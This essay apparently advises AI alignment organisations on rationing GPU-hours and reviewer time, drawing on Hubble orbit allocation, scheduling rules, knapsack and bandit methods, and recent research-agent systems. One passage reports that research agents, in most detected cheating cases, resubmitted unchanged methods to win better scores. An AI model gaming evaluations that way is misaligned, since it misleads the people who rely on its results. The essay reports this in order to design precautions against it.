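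More generally, several people in the article said that researchers who did not work on language models often had requests refused or got too little compute to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said that foundational research still received most of its compute and that hundreds of projects were exploring long-term questions. Both accounts could be true, since research on language models can also be long-term.

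Giving a project too little compute to test its idea can be worse than refusing it, because the organisation uses up processor time and learns nothing. When a senior scientist and a proposer disagree about whether an approach will work, they could first agree on a pilot whose result would change the sceptic's mind, and the organisation would then fund it in full.

### Reserving a share for large or exploratory work

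If an organisation suspects its scores are biased against some kinds of proposal but can't correct them directly, it can set aside part of the scarce resource for those proposals. The Hubble programme has done this for large requests for many years.

STScI expected to award up to 2,700 orbits in the latest round and set aside about 675, a quarter, for Large and Treasury programmes (*Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34*). Two rounds earlier, it also set aside a quarter, 800 of 3,200 (*Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 32*). In 2008 the share was nearer a third, according to Brotherton, who put the reserve at about 1,100 of 3,500 orbits, with another 400 to subsidise larger proposals that the ordinary panels approved.

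STScI uses separate pools so that good proposals of different sizes have similar chances of success. Hamanowicz counts the orbits requested from each pool, and dividing that count by the pool's size shows how closely STScI matched supply to demand in the latest round.

| Size of request | Orbits requested | Orbits available | Requested for each one available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small and Small | 9,104 | 1,350 | 6.7 |
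| Medium | 6,281 | 675 | 9.3 |
| Large | 5,102 | 675 | 7.6 |

The match is rough, and Medium requests face the most competition. Smaller requests also seem to have still had an advantage in the previous round. STScI accepted one in 5.3 observing proposals but only one in 6.5 requested orbits, so the successful proposals were smaller than average.

Within each pool, panels rank proposals by scientific merit, not merit per orbit, and recommend them in order until the orbits run out. Reviewers grade a proposal's importance to its own subfield, its importance to other fields, and its suitability and feasibility, and weight the three grades equally. The number of orbits it needs is just one consideration in the third grade. Reviewers also have to accept or reject each request as it stands.

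Ranking by merit alone would do more harm if all the proposals competed for one pool, because a single Large programme can use as many orbits as dozens of Very Small ones. Within the Medium list, the largest request is at most about twice the size of the smallest, so dividing merit by orbits would change the order much less. Separate lists therefore have a second benefit for an organisation whose reviewers won't use ratio scores.

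Separate pools also protect large proposals from panels that want to fund as many projects as possible. Brotherton wrote that his colleagues sometimes preferred one large programme near the cutoff to several smaller ones, and sometimes the reverse. Under an earlier rule, STScI let each panel award a fixed number of Medium proposals and did not count them against the panel's orbits, so rejecting one did not free up orbits for small proposals.

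But similar success rates are not evidence that STScI has divided the orbits well. It could accept one in seven proposals of every size even if its weakest Large programme achieved less per orbit than dozens of rejected small ones. An organisation that wants the most value should compare the last project funded from each pool and move hours to the pool whose last project has the higher ratio score. Hubble's rules allow some of this, because a senior committee can recommend more or fewer orbits for Medium programmes.

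The value lost to a reserve is roughly its size multiplied by the gap between the main list's cutoff and the average ratio score of the projects the reserve funds. Suppose an organisation sets aside 30 reviewer hours for exploratory work with an average ratio score of 0.9, while the cutoff elsewhere is 1.5. By its own scores, it loses 30 × 0.6 = 18 units. The reserve is worthwhile only if exploratory projects are worth at least two thirds more than their scores. An organisation with good evidence that its scores are too low for exploratory projects would do better to correct them, since a fixed share can't adapt to the quality of each quarter's exploratory proposals.

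A separate list for large projects can raise the total value even when the scores are accurate. In the original example with 84 thousand GPU-hours, the greedy rule skipped A, which was slightly too large to fit, and the organisation got 178 units. If it had reserved 60 thousand GPU-hours for one large project, it would have funded A, B, C and E and got 196. But if A had been worth only 60 units, the same reserve would have produced 166, 12 fewer than the greedy rule. The organisation should therefore release the reserve to the main list when no large proposal is good enough.

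Large and risky projects displace the least other work when the resource would otherwise go unused. After NASA postponed a mission to service Hubble from October 2008 to May 2009, the telescope began to run out of approved work. STScI asked for extra proposals at three weeks' notice, but only large or "innovative/risky" ones, according to Discover Magazine's *HST Cycle 16 and a Half*.

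## Running the queue as projects arrive and results come in

Choosing the best set of projects for a quarter solves only part of the problem, because new proposals arrive later and early results change what the funded projects are worth. *Project Selection Under Uncertainty* (Kavadias and Loch, 2004), a book on choosing company research projects, treats the annual review as just one of the important decisions, along with screening ideas as they emerge and setting priorities among projects already under way.

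### Which project goes first

Suppose the organisation has accepted two projects and will finish both, so it only has to decide the order. Its reviewers have 10 hours a week. Project X loses 6 units of value for each week until it finishes and needs 30 reviewer hours. Project Y loses 4 units a week and needs 10 hours.

| Order | X finishes after | Y finishes after | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
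| Y first | 4 weeks | 1 week | 6 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 28 |
| X first | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 34 |

Y should go first, although X loses more each week. Doing Y first delays X by one week and loses 6 units, while doing X first delays Y by three weeks and loses 12.

*Smith's rule* gives this order without the need to work out every schedule. It divides each project's weekly delay cost by the hours that project needs and puts the highest ratio first. Y scores 0.4 and X scores 0.2, so Y goes first. Smith proved in 1956 that this order has the lowest total cost when one resource handles one job at a time, as Skutella explains in *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound*. Swapping two neighbouring projects that are in the wrong order lowers the total and leaves every other project's finishing time unchanged.

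The numerator of Smith's ratio is the value a project loses per week of delay, whereas the ratio score uses the project's whole value. The two rankings agree if every project loses the same percentage of its value each week. They can differ a lot if some results hold their value and others don't. For example, a theory paper worth 200 units that will be just as useful next year can wait behind a test worth 40 units that has to inform a decision next month.

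The rule also works fairly well in more complicated conditions. *WSRPT is 1.2259-competitive for Weighted Completion Time Scheduling* (Jamalabadi and Schwiegelshohn, 2023) reports that when several identical machines work in parallel, the rule's total weighted completion time is at most about 21% higher than the best schedule's. If jobs arrive over time and can pause without loss, a version that divides by the remaining time has a total at most about 23% higher than that of the best schedule made with hindsight.

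Deadlines are a bigger problem. *An Experimental Investigation on the Performance of Priority Rules* (Melchiors, Kolisch and Kanet) simulated organisations where projects arrive at random, take unpredictable amounts of time and lose value only if they finish late. Averaged over 1,152 set-ups, Smith's rule led to 98% as much weighted lateness as a random order. First come, first served led to 63%, and the best rule, which also took account of due dates, led to 31%. Smith's rule does badly here because it ignores due dates. An organisation should use it only for projects that lose value steadily, and schedule any project with a fixed decision date backwards from that date.

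### When results change the order

Smith's rule takes delay costs as known. In *Optimal project sequencing with recourse at a scarce resource*, Kavadias and Loch (2003) study a harder case, in which a project's prospects change as work proceeds. With two projects, the organisation estimates how much each would lose by waiting until the other was finished. It works on the one that would lose more, and can switch later. X would lose 6 units by waiting for Y, and Y would lose 12 by waiting for X, so the organisation again starts with Y.

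Kavadias and Loch show that this policy is the best possible under four conditions. Research often breaks three of them.

| Condition | Does research meet it? |
|---|---|
| Delay costs keep rising, however well or badly the project is going | Often not. Once another group has published the answer, further delay may cost nothing. |
| There is no discounting, or delay costs outweigh it | Usually, over a few months. A discount rate of 20% a year removes only about 3% of a project's value in ten weeks. |
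| Nobody abandons a project because of how it is going while it uses the scarce resource | Not for exploratory work, where stopping early saves much of the resource. |
| There are no random delays | No. Training runs crash, and teams wait for data or processors. |

According to Kavadias and Loch, the conditions often hold for tests and one-off analyses at a specialised resource. Finished papers waiting for one senior reviewer are a similar case, because the reviewer will probably read each paper to the end. The policy is therefore better suited to final checks than to the research that precedes them.

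### Accepting proposals as they arrive

An organisation that accepts every decent proposal may have nothing left for an excellent one next month, but if it waits for excellent ones, it may end the quarter with unused resources. It needs a cutoff that reflects what is likely to arrive later.

In an invented example, an organisation has prepaid for 300,000 GPU-hours that expire after 12 weeks. In a typical week, it receives the following requests.

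| Value per thousand GPU-hours | Thousand GPU-hours requested |
|---|---|
| Above 4 | 10 |
| 2 to 4 | 15 |
| 1 to 2 | 30 |

The organisation can use 25 thousand GPU-hours a week, which is just enough to run every proposal with a ratio score above 2. A score of 2 is therefore its first cutoff and an estimate of the shadow price of GPU time for the quarter.

The cutoff should move as the organisation spends its hours. Suppose only 90 thousand hours remain after six weeks, or 15 thousand for each week left. If requests are spread evenly within each band, the cutoff rises to about 3.3. If 240 thousand remain, or 40 thousand a week, it falls to 1.5. In the final week, any project with positive value is worth accepting if it can finish in time and nothing better needs the hours.

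A large project needs a higher ratio score than a small one to be worth accepting. If the organisation gives 60 thousand GPU-hours to one project at the start, it has 20 thousand a week for everything else, and the cutoff rises from 2 to about 2.7. The projects it then turns away have an average ratio score of about 2.3, so the large project needs to be worth more than 140 units, rather than the 120 the original cutoff would suggest.

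A new organisation may have no records to forecast from. Mathematicians call its problem the *online knapsack problem*, in which items arrive one at a time and each decision is final. One rule needs only a lowest and a highest plausible ratio score, *L* and *U*. When the organisation has spent a share *z* of its budget, the cutoff is

*L* × *e*^((1 + ln(*U*/*L*)) × *z* − 1), or *L* if that is higher.

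If ratio scores run from 0.5 to 8, the organisation accepts everything until it has spent about 27% of its GPU-hours. The cutoff then rises to 1.2 when half the hours are spent, 3.1 at three quarters and 5.5 at nine tenths. As long as each project is small, the total value is at least 1 ÷ (1 + ln(*U*/*L*)), or 27%, of what perfect foresight would have achieved. This guarantee is low because it covers the worst possible sequence of proposals. The rule also ignores how much time is left, so a high cutoff can let hours expire unused. An organisation with even a rough forecast should use that instead.

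Size can matter even when ratio scores are equal, because small early projects can take the space that a large later one needs. *The Competitive Ratio of Threshold Policies for Online Unit-density Knapsack Problems* (2019) covers the case where value is proportional to size. Its rule accepts only items above a fixed minimum size, chosen at random at the start. On average, this yields at least three sevenths of the best total value possible if items could be divided.

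Both rules assume that the organisation must answer each proposal at once, which is seldom true. Suppose a proposal for 1% of the budget arrives first. If the organisation accepts it and the next proposal offers the same value per unit of budget but needs the whole budget, it loses 99% of what it could have had. If it refuses and nothing else arrives, it gets nothing. A waiting list avoids this choice. In *Online Simple Knapsack with Reservation Costs* (2020), holding an item in reserve incurs a fee equal to a fixed fraction of the item's value. When that fraction is a quarter, the paper's best strategy guarantees at least 44% of the total possible with hindsight.

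When a research organisation reserves a proposal, most of the loss comes from delay. If the organisation decides once a month, a proposal waits about two weeks on average, and Project Y would lose 8 units in that time. Monthly decisions are sensible when most proposals lose less than that, provided urgent ones have a quicker route.

Unlike prepaid GPU-hours, unused reviewer hours can't be saved for later. A cutoff can stop the organisation from promising too much future review time, but if a reviewer is free now, even a project below the cutoff is better than nothing. Keeping a few short tasks ready will fill these gaps.

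### Releasing resources in stages

When the organisation accepts a project, it can release only enough of the budget for the first stage, then look at the result and decide whether to release more.

*Successive halving* is a simple way to do this when several candidates compete on the same measure, such as training methods tested on one benchmark. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes giving every candidate the same small budget, dropping the worse half, and repeating with the rest until one remains. Each round uses the same total budget, so each survivor's share doubles. The schedule for eight candidates and 2,400 GPU-hours is as follows.

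| Round | Candidates | GPU-hours each | Total for the round | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 800 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 800 | 700 |

The two finalists each get 700 GPU-hours. An equal split would have given each of the eight candidates 300, and giving each of them 700 would have taken 5,600.

The saving depends on how well early results predict later ones. Successive halving may drop a slow-starting method after 100 GPU-hours even though it would have won after 700. *Hyperband* (2016) reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, starting some runs with many candidates and short tests and others with a few candidates and long tests.

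Chen and colleagues worry about the same weakness in alignment research. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days. The researchers call for work on which short tests that need little compute predict the results of long ones. Until somebody finds such tests, a first round of 100 GPU-hours could remove the methods that matter for those failures.

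Luck is another problem. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues detected, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Even without cheating, picking the highest score favors lucky results, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Retesting the finalists from scratch before the last round is a precaution that uses few resources.

Successive halving also uses reviewer time if people have to judge the results. The schedule above produces 14 sets of results, which would take 7 hours to review at half an hour each. The method is a good choice when GPU-hours are scarce and benchmark scores replace most human judging, but it may be a poor one when reviewer time is the scarcest resource.

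### Which uncertain project to investigate first

Candidates often differ in the resources needed to learn about them. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979. In an invented example, an organisation wants one fix for a flaw in its monitor and could pilot either of two methods. It converts the hours each pilot takes into units of value by multiplying them by their shadow price.

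| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pilot | 5 | 15 |
| Possible values | 200 (20% chance) or 0 | 80 or 20 (equal chances) |
| Average value minus cost | 35 | 35 |
| Reservation value | 175 | 50 |

On average the two methods look equally good. *Weitzman's rule* separates them by what he called the reservation value, which is how good a fix the organisation would already need to have before the pilot stopped being worth its cost. If the organisation already has a fix worth *z*, the pilot for P adds 0.2 × (200 − *z*) on average, which equals its cost of 5 when *z* is 175. For Q, 0.5 × (80 − *z*) equals the cost of 15 when *z* is 50.

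The rule is to investigate options in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best option so far is worth more than every remaining reservation value. The organisation should therefore try P first. If P works, which happens one time in five, the organisation can skip Q and save the 15 units that Q's pilot would use. This plan is therefore worth 63 units on average, compared with 60 for starting with Q. For the same reason, tests of long shots should often come early if they use few resources.

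The rule assumes that the organisation will use only one of the options, each pilot settles the question, the options are independent, and the organisation can return to an option it has already tested. Competing fixes for one flaw may roughly meet these conditions, unless the methods share an assumption. The rule does not fit a programme of projects that are all useful together, because the organisation would use more than one of them.

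*Dynamic project selection* (2018) examines a company choosing between projects from two divisions, where each division can spend money to learn more. When the two projects are close and both uncertain, the company may do best by having one division investigate first, but only if it plans to ask the other when no good news comes. Otherwise it would pay for information that could not change its choice.

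The *Gittins index* extends the ratio score to projects that produce results in stages. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of being promising, and it takes 10 reviewer hours to find out. If it is promising, 10 more hours will produce 100 units of value. If not, it will produce nothing.

Always spending all 20 hours would yield 30 units on average, or 1.5 an hour. Stopping after a bad first stage would yield the same 30 units in an average of 13 hours, or about 2.3 an hour. The Gittins index is the highest ratio of average value to average hours under any plan for when to stop, with later value and later hours both discounted, though discounting makes little difference over a few weeks. If the alternative is an ordinary project worth 2 units an hour, the organisation should start the exploratory one. The exploratory project's index rises to 10 after a good first stage and drops to zero after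 a bad one, in which case the organisation should switch to the ordinary project.

Always working on the project with the highest index gives the greatest total discounted value if the organisation works on one project at a time, switching is free, projects are independent, and projects don't change while nobody works on them. Jacko (2005) calls the last assumption unrealistic. In alignment research, a waiting project can change because other groups publish and developers replace the models it was meant to study.

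Mathematicians call the version without that assumption the *restless bandit* problem. Kavadias and Loch noted in 2003 that nobody had solved it in general for projects with different delay costs. *Dynamic priority allocation via restless bandit marginal productivity indices* (Niño-Mora, 2023) surveys ways to build similar indices for it. An organisation with rough value scores would gain little from the full mathematics. It can score a staged project by its best stopping plan and rescore it when something outside the project changes.

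### How AI agents ration their experiments

Since 2025, researchers have tested similar ideas on AI agents that run many experiments. These tests are quick to repeat because a program scores every result.

Some systems have agents stop training runs that look unlikely to beat the best result so far. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) fits a curve to a run's progress every 30 seconds and stops the run if the predicted result is worse than the best on record by more than a set margin. *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare each run with the best completed one every 15 minutes. The model stopped 62.1% of runs early across four tasks, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of GPU time. The final trained models scored 6% to 15% higher than those from a grid search, which tries a fixed set of training settings. That improvement came from the whole system, not just the early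 stops.

If a run stops early, no one learns how well it would have done, so *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 682 finished runs to test the forecasts behind such decisions. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. A score of 0 meant no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On smooth curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and a curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.43 and the program 0.13.

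In one experiment, the forecasts overcame the main weakness of successive halving. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in a code change that took effect after the first 20% of training. Keeping whichever run was ahead at that point picked the better one 46% of the time. Two language models that read a description of the change picked the better run in all 36 pairs. But no forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. As with near-miss proposals, an organisation that stops runs on a model's advice should choose a few of those runs at random and let them continue.

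*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) chooses which research direction gets the next attempt, spreading attempts widely at first and concentrating them as the budget runs down. If two directions have average scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the system is twice as likely to choose the first when the whole budget is left, four times as likely when half is left, and 16 times as likely when a quarter is left. Exploring widely early on makes sense because a discovery is worth more when there is still time to use it.

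On 12 AI research tasks, the system scored 10.3% higher than an agent that kept refining a single line of work, and made 50.6% fewer attempts. The drop in attempts is the more reliable finding. Without one task, the lead in score falls below 4%. When Yu and colleagues ran three searches per task with a smaller model on a different benchmark, the scores were nearly equal, but the system still made 24% fewer attempts. They gave both methods the same budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so the results do not show how many GPU-hours the system saves.

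Repeated short contests can also beat both a single long run and several separate runs. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at different levels, each refining its own early idea. Their method starts four agents with about 6% of the budget each and lets the best one continue alone. After a third of the budget is used, and again after two thirds, four new copies of the agent start with the leader's files but not its conversation history, and compete in the same way. The three contests together use about 72% of the budget.

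Across 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. Both parts of the method helped in tests on 11 of the tasks. Single runs scored 0.45, clearing the history alone raised that to 0.55, contests alone raised it to 0.57, and the two together raised it to 0.71. Human teams can't clear their memories, but an organisation could ask somebody new to look at a stalled project's data before deciding whether to continue it.

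*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) re-ranks its agents' ideas after every round and adjusts how many to test at once. On one task, switching to a fixed schedule lowered the score from 90.5 to 88.1, while removing the step that groups and ranks the ideas lowered it to 85.9. Ranking seems to matter more than flexible scheduling, at least on that task. But the ranking can be badly wrong. In one round on another task, the top-ranked idea in a group of six scored 0.119, while the fifth scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far.

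Agents may also use a budget better if they can see it. In a test of web searching in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an ordinary agent never got more than 30.7% of answers right, however many searches it could make. A budget-aware one improved from 29.8% to 37.4% as its allowance grew. *RSIGym* (2026) applies the idea to research agents by deducting every experiment from a budget, showing them how much is left and stopping all work that draws on the budget when it reaches zero.

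These systems all rely on automatic scores that arrive quickly. They are good models for the part of a queue that can be scored by a benchmark, but they are weak evidence about how to ration senior reviewers' time among open-ended projects.

### Rules for day-to-day running

The first rule is to limit the number of projects under way. If the reviewers divide their 10 weekly hours equally between X and Y, Y finishes after two weeks and X after four, and they lose 32 units to delay. Doing Y first reduces the loss to 28, and X still finishes after four weeks. In a steady queue, the average time a project takes, in months, equals the number under way divided by the number finished each month. An organisation that finishes two projects a month takes an average of six months per project with 12 under way, and three months with six.

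The limit shouldn't be so low that the scarce resource sits idle. If a typical project needs its reviewer one day in four and spends the other three waiting for experiments, each reviewer needs at least four projects, and perhaps a fifth in case one gets stuck. Finished work waiting for review should count towards the limit. Otherwise agents can keep starting projects whose results nobody has time to review.

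Interrupting a project is worthwhile less often than it seems, because a project close to completion needs little more of the resource. Suppose Y has 5 of its 10 hours left when a new project arrives that also needs 10 hours. Finishing Y first delays the new project by half a week, while interrupting Y delays it by a full week and loses 4 units of value. Interrupting is worthwhile only if the new project would lose more than 8 units per week of delay. This threshold rises to 9.6 if restarting Y takes two extra hours, and it would be only 4 if Y had not yet started. Teams should stop a training run only when they have just saved the model, because they lose any work done since the last save.

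Reviewers should re-score a project when it finishes a stage, when a related result comes out, or when its forecast hours change substantially. A regular review catches any other changes. Reviewing 40 projects at 15 minutes each takes 10 hours, so a weekly review would take up all of a 10-hour week, while a quarterly one would take less than a tenth of the available time. Reviewers can save more time by skipping projects whose scores are too far from the cutoff to cross it.

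Small changes in score shouldn't change the order. If value scores are often wrong by 25%, the organisation can require a new project to score at least 25% higher than the current one before interrupting work for it. If teams still often stop before reaching their next result, or spend many hours restarting old work, the margin is too small.

Long projects can wait forever behind a steady supply of short ones. This order may be correct, since each short project may produce more value per hour, but the long project's team deserves to know. After a project has waited for two quarters, the organisation should reject it, shrink it or give it a start date. It should also check whether the cost of delay has grown since the last estimate.

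A growing pile of unread results is more worrying, because finished work should usually be at the top of the queue. A result worth 40 units that needs only a 4-hour check has a ratio score of 10, higher than almost any new project. If such results are piling up, reviewers are probably giving too much time to new work. If most of the results are weak and only one in ten is likely to be worth 40 units, the ratio score is 1, and the organisation should make its agents test more before submitting and submit less. If the pile keeps growing while processors are idle, reviewer time may have become the binding constraint, and the whole queue needs to be ranked again.

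## Re-ranking when a different resource becomes the limit

Suppose the invented organisation buys more processors, raising its supply from 84 thousand to 130 thousand GPU-hours a quarter, while its reviewer hours stay at 65. The six proposals need 128 thousand GPU-hours in total, so the organisation now has enough processor time for all of them. But they also need 147 reviewer hours, more than twice what it has. Reviewer time is now the only binding constraint, so the proposals should be ranked by value per reviewer hour.

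| Project | Value per thousand GPU-hours | Old place | Value per reviewer hour | New place | GPU-hours used per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Theory paper | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 17 |
| B. Interpretability study | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 125 |
| E. Test dataset | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 667 |
| F. Replications | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2,500 |
| A. Large training study | 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3,000 |
| D. Automated sweep | 1.3 | 6 | 10.4 | 1 | 8,000 |

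The order nearly reverses, from C, B, E, F, A, D to D, F, A, E, B, C. The greedy rule funds D, F, A and E, which use 47 reviewer hours and yield 198 units, and no other set yields more. Under the old order, the organisation would again fund only C and F, for 50 units, and leave 119 thousand GPU-hours unused.

The ranking reverses because the projects differ in how many GPU-hours they use per reviewer hour, as shown in the last column. A project's value per reviewer hour is its value per GPU-hour multiplied by that number. C is worth 23 times as much as D per GPU-hour, but D uses 480 times as many GPU-hours per reviewer hour, so D is worth about 21 times as much as C per reviewer hour.

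Projects rise in the ranking if they need a lot of computing and a program can mostly check their results, such as automated sweeps, replications, and training studies whose results can be summarized in a few benchmark scores. Projects fall if they need little computing but take a long time to judge, such as theory, close study of a model's internals, and open-ended papers written by agents. A project that needs little computing and little time to judge can rank high in both orders.

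### Changing the denominator

The organisation can re-rank its queue in five steps:

1. Confirm that the change has lasted, by checking over several weeks which resource has work waiting for it and which goes unused.
2. Recompute the shadow prices with the new supplies. Here the price of GPU time falls to zero. The price of a reviewer hour becomes 1 unit, because B is the first project that no longer fits and would yield 1 unit for each extra hour if it could be split.
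3. Re-score every project, waiting or running, on what it still needs.
4. Move resources to the new set of projects, and look for ways to use the slack resource to save the scarce one.
5. Revise the proposal form and the cutoffs.

One bad week is weak evidence of a lasting change. If reviewers fall behind in one week out of five for ordinary reasons, and the weeks are independent, three bad weeks in a row would happen by chance only once in 125 times. But the weeks often aren't independent, because one conference deadline can account for all three. The organisation should therefore also check whether the cause is lasting, such as resignations or new processors, or temporary, such as a deadline.

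The new prices can reverse decisions about proposals. Suppose one proposal is worth 9 units and needs 7 thousand GPU-hours and 6 reviewer hours. When only GPU-hours were short, at 1.5 units per thousand, its charge was 10.5 units and the organisation would have rejected it. Its charge is now 6 units, so it qualifies. Another proposal, worth 20 units, needs one thousand GPU-hours and 30 reviewer hours. Its charge rises from 1.5 units to 30, so it no longer qualifies. Reviewers should re-score recently rejected proposals as well as the current list, because some were rejected for reasons that no longer apply.

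The proposal form needs changing because it affects what people propose. A form written when processors were scarce probably asks for the size of every training run and has only one line for supervision. The new form should ask for reviewer hours at each stage, the share of results that a program can score, and who can judge the rest.

### What it is worth to relax the limit

More processors now add nothing. The best set uses 122 thousand GPU-hours, so the last 8 thousand that the organisation bought are unused. The earlier part of the purchase was worthwhile, because with 65 reviewer hours the best total rises from 150 units at 84 thousand GPU-hours to 182 at 105 thousand and 198 at 122 thousand. An organisation that recalculated after each batch of processors would have known when to stop buying.

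Extra reviewer time adds value in steps. Four more hours would add 4 units and 18 would add 20. Twenty-two would add 40, because B would then fit alongside the four projects already funded.

The organisation could also reduce how much reviewing a project needs. Suppose a proof-checking tool cuts C's review from 60 hours to 15. C then fits in the 18 hours left over, and the total rises from 198 units to 228. When only GPU-hours were short, the tool would have added nothing, because C was already in the best set and reviewers had time to spare. If both resources were short, at 84 thousand GPU-hours and 65 reviewer hours, the tool would raise the best total from 150 units to 176.

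Building the tool also takes reviewer time. If it takes up to 3 hours, the organisation gets the full 30 units this quarter. If it takes between 3 and 7 hours, C fits only if the organisation drops F, and the gain falls to 10. If it takes longer than that, building it produces no net gain this quarter. But the organisation has 18 reviewer hours that no funded project needs and that it can't save for later, so it could use them to build the tool now and review C next quarter.

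A checking tool may also create new work for people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs on which it trains models. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could vet them, and flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Human reviewers also dismissed some real problems as false alarms. The 15 hours for C should therefore include time to deal with the tool's warnings.

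In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One team rebuilt the review system, while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated each one only after fixing it. The freeze stopped new work from reaching the reviewers and gave the people who made the environments time to do some of the checking. An organisation with too few reviewers could similarly have research teams check one another's unread results before starting anything new.

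### Projects already under way

Work already done on a project may not reduce its need for the newly scarce resource. Suppose A has completed its training runs when reviewer time becomes the limit. It would be at the top of the old list because it needs almost no more GPU time. But if nobody has read its results, it still needs all 20 reviewer hours, so its new ratio score is 4.5, the same as if it had never started.

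C could be in the opposite position if reviewers had already spent 42 of its 60 hours. It would then need only 18 more, its ratio score would be 1.67, and it would fit exactly beside D, F, A and E. The total would be 228 units, the same as with the checking tool. If C still needed more than 18 hours but no more than 22, the organisation should drop F and finish C, for a total of 208. If C needed more than 22, the organisation should set it aside.

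Setting a project aside can add to the work it needs. A reviewer who returns to a half-read proof after three months may have to read it again, and those hours count when C is next scored. Moving people also takes longer than moving processors. An engineer who has spent a year speeding up training runs may need months to become a good judge of results, and will take up a senior reviewer's time meanwhile. Plans that rely on such transfers should therefore allow for review capacity to fall before it rises.

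### False alarms and repeated reversals

Suppose a new order would bring in 4 extra units a month for as long as the change in resources lasts. Reorganising the work loses 6 units, and undoing it loses another 6. If the change lasts six months, switching at once gains 24 − 6 = 18 units. If it is a false alarm that ends after two weeks, switching gains 2 units but loses 12, for a net loss of 10.

The organisation could instead wait two weeks to find out whether the change will last. Waiting forgoes 2 units if it does and saves 10 if it doesn't, so switching at once is better only if the organisation is at least 83% sure that it will. Most early signs don't justify that much confidence, but a signed contract for new processors might, and then there is no reason to wait.

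Even after a real change, two resources may be almost equally scarce, and small errors in their estimated prices can then keep reversing the order. The ranking of A and B depends on the relative price of review, which is the price of a reviewer hour divided by the price of a thousand GPU-hours. Their combined scores tie when this ratio is about 0.70. A ranks first when the ratio is higher, because A needs less review, and B ranks first when it is lower.

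One remedy is to require a margin before switching. With a margin of 25%, A moves ahead only when the relative price rises above 0.87, and B moves back ahead only when it falls below 0.56. The organisation can also change its working price gradually, moving it a quarter of the way towards the latest estimate each month.

| Month | Latest estimate | Working price | First by latest estimate | First with margin | First by working price |
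|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | A | B | B |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | B | B | B |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.67 | A | B | B |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | B | B | B |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | A | A | A |

An organisation that re-ranks its proposals after every new estimate reverses the order five times in six months, so a project that needs two months of steady work would never get that time. Either remedy reduces the five reversals to one.

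If the relative price jumps from 0.60 to 0.95 and stays there, the margin allows a switch in the first month and the working price allows it in the second. If the price instead settles at 0.80, A should go first, but the margin never allows the switch, while the working price allows it in the third month. A margin is therefore better when switching causes large losses, and a gradually adjusted working price is better when small losses could continue for years.

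### Rules that outlive the shortage

In Goldratt's theory of constraints, managers find the constraint, make the best use of it, fit everything else around it, increase its capacity, and start again once the constraint has moved. His last step includes a warning not to let inertia become the next constraint. Managers make rules to protect a bottleneck, and people keep following them after it has gone.

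Martin doubles the capacity of the factory's one overloaded department. The factory can then make all 100 units of Y and all 50 units of Z that its customers want, with time to spare in every department, so demand is the new limit. Its earnings before running costs rise from $32,500 to $38,500 a week. If the factory kept its old production plan, which allowed for only 30 units of Z, it would forgo the extra $6,000 a week and its new machines would stand idle.

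A research organisation could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that when processors were scarce, it barred any project from using more than 50 thousand GPU-hours. If it keeps the rule after the new processors arrive, it can't fund A, and its best set is B, D and E, worth 128 units instead of 198. Habits can cause similar harm without a written rule. Researchers who learned to run each experiment once to save GPU time may keep sending reviewers ambiguous results that three more runs would have settled.

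Each rule should include the shortage that justifies it and expire on a set date unless somebody shows that the shortage still exists. Habits are harder to find, but one way is to ask a few teams what they would do differently if the formerly scarce resource were unlimited.

### Does this neglect the hardest questions?

When reviewer time is scarce, the automated sweep ranks first and the theory paper last. Critics could reasonably object that alignment is hard largely because nobody knows how to check whether a capable AI system is safe. An organisation that prefers work that is easy to check may keep improving benchmark scores while postponing the most important questions until a quarter when reviewers are free.

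One reply is that importance belongs in the value score, so if the theory paper (C) matters more than its score of 30 suggests, estimators should raise the score. C and D together would use all 65 reviewer hours, so for that pair to beat the current set, C would have to be worth more than 146 units, nearly five times its present score. B could displace E and F if it were worth more than 56 units instead of 40. For that to be true, its present score would only have to be about 30% too low, which is an ordinary error.

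This reply works only if the scores can be corrected, and the evidence for correcting them is harder to get when the work is hard to judge. Estimators can check their forecast for a sweep within weeks, but a theory paper may take years to prove useful or useless. Correcting for unreliable estimates pulls the theory paper's score towards the average, even if it is one of the rare papers that matter a great deal. And if the organisation never funds theory, it will never collect evidence that the scores were too low.

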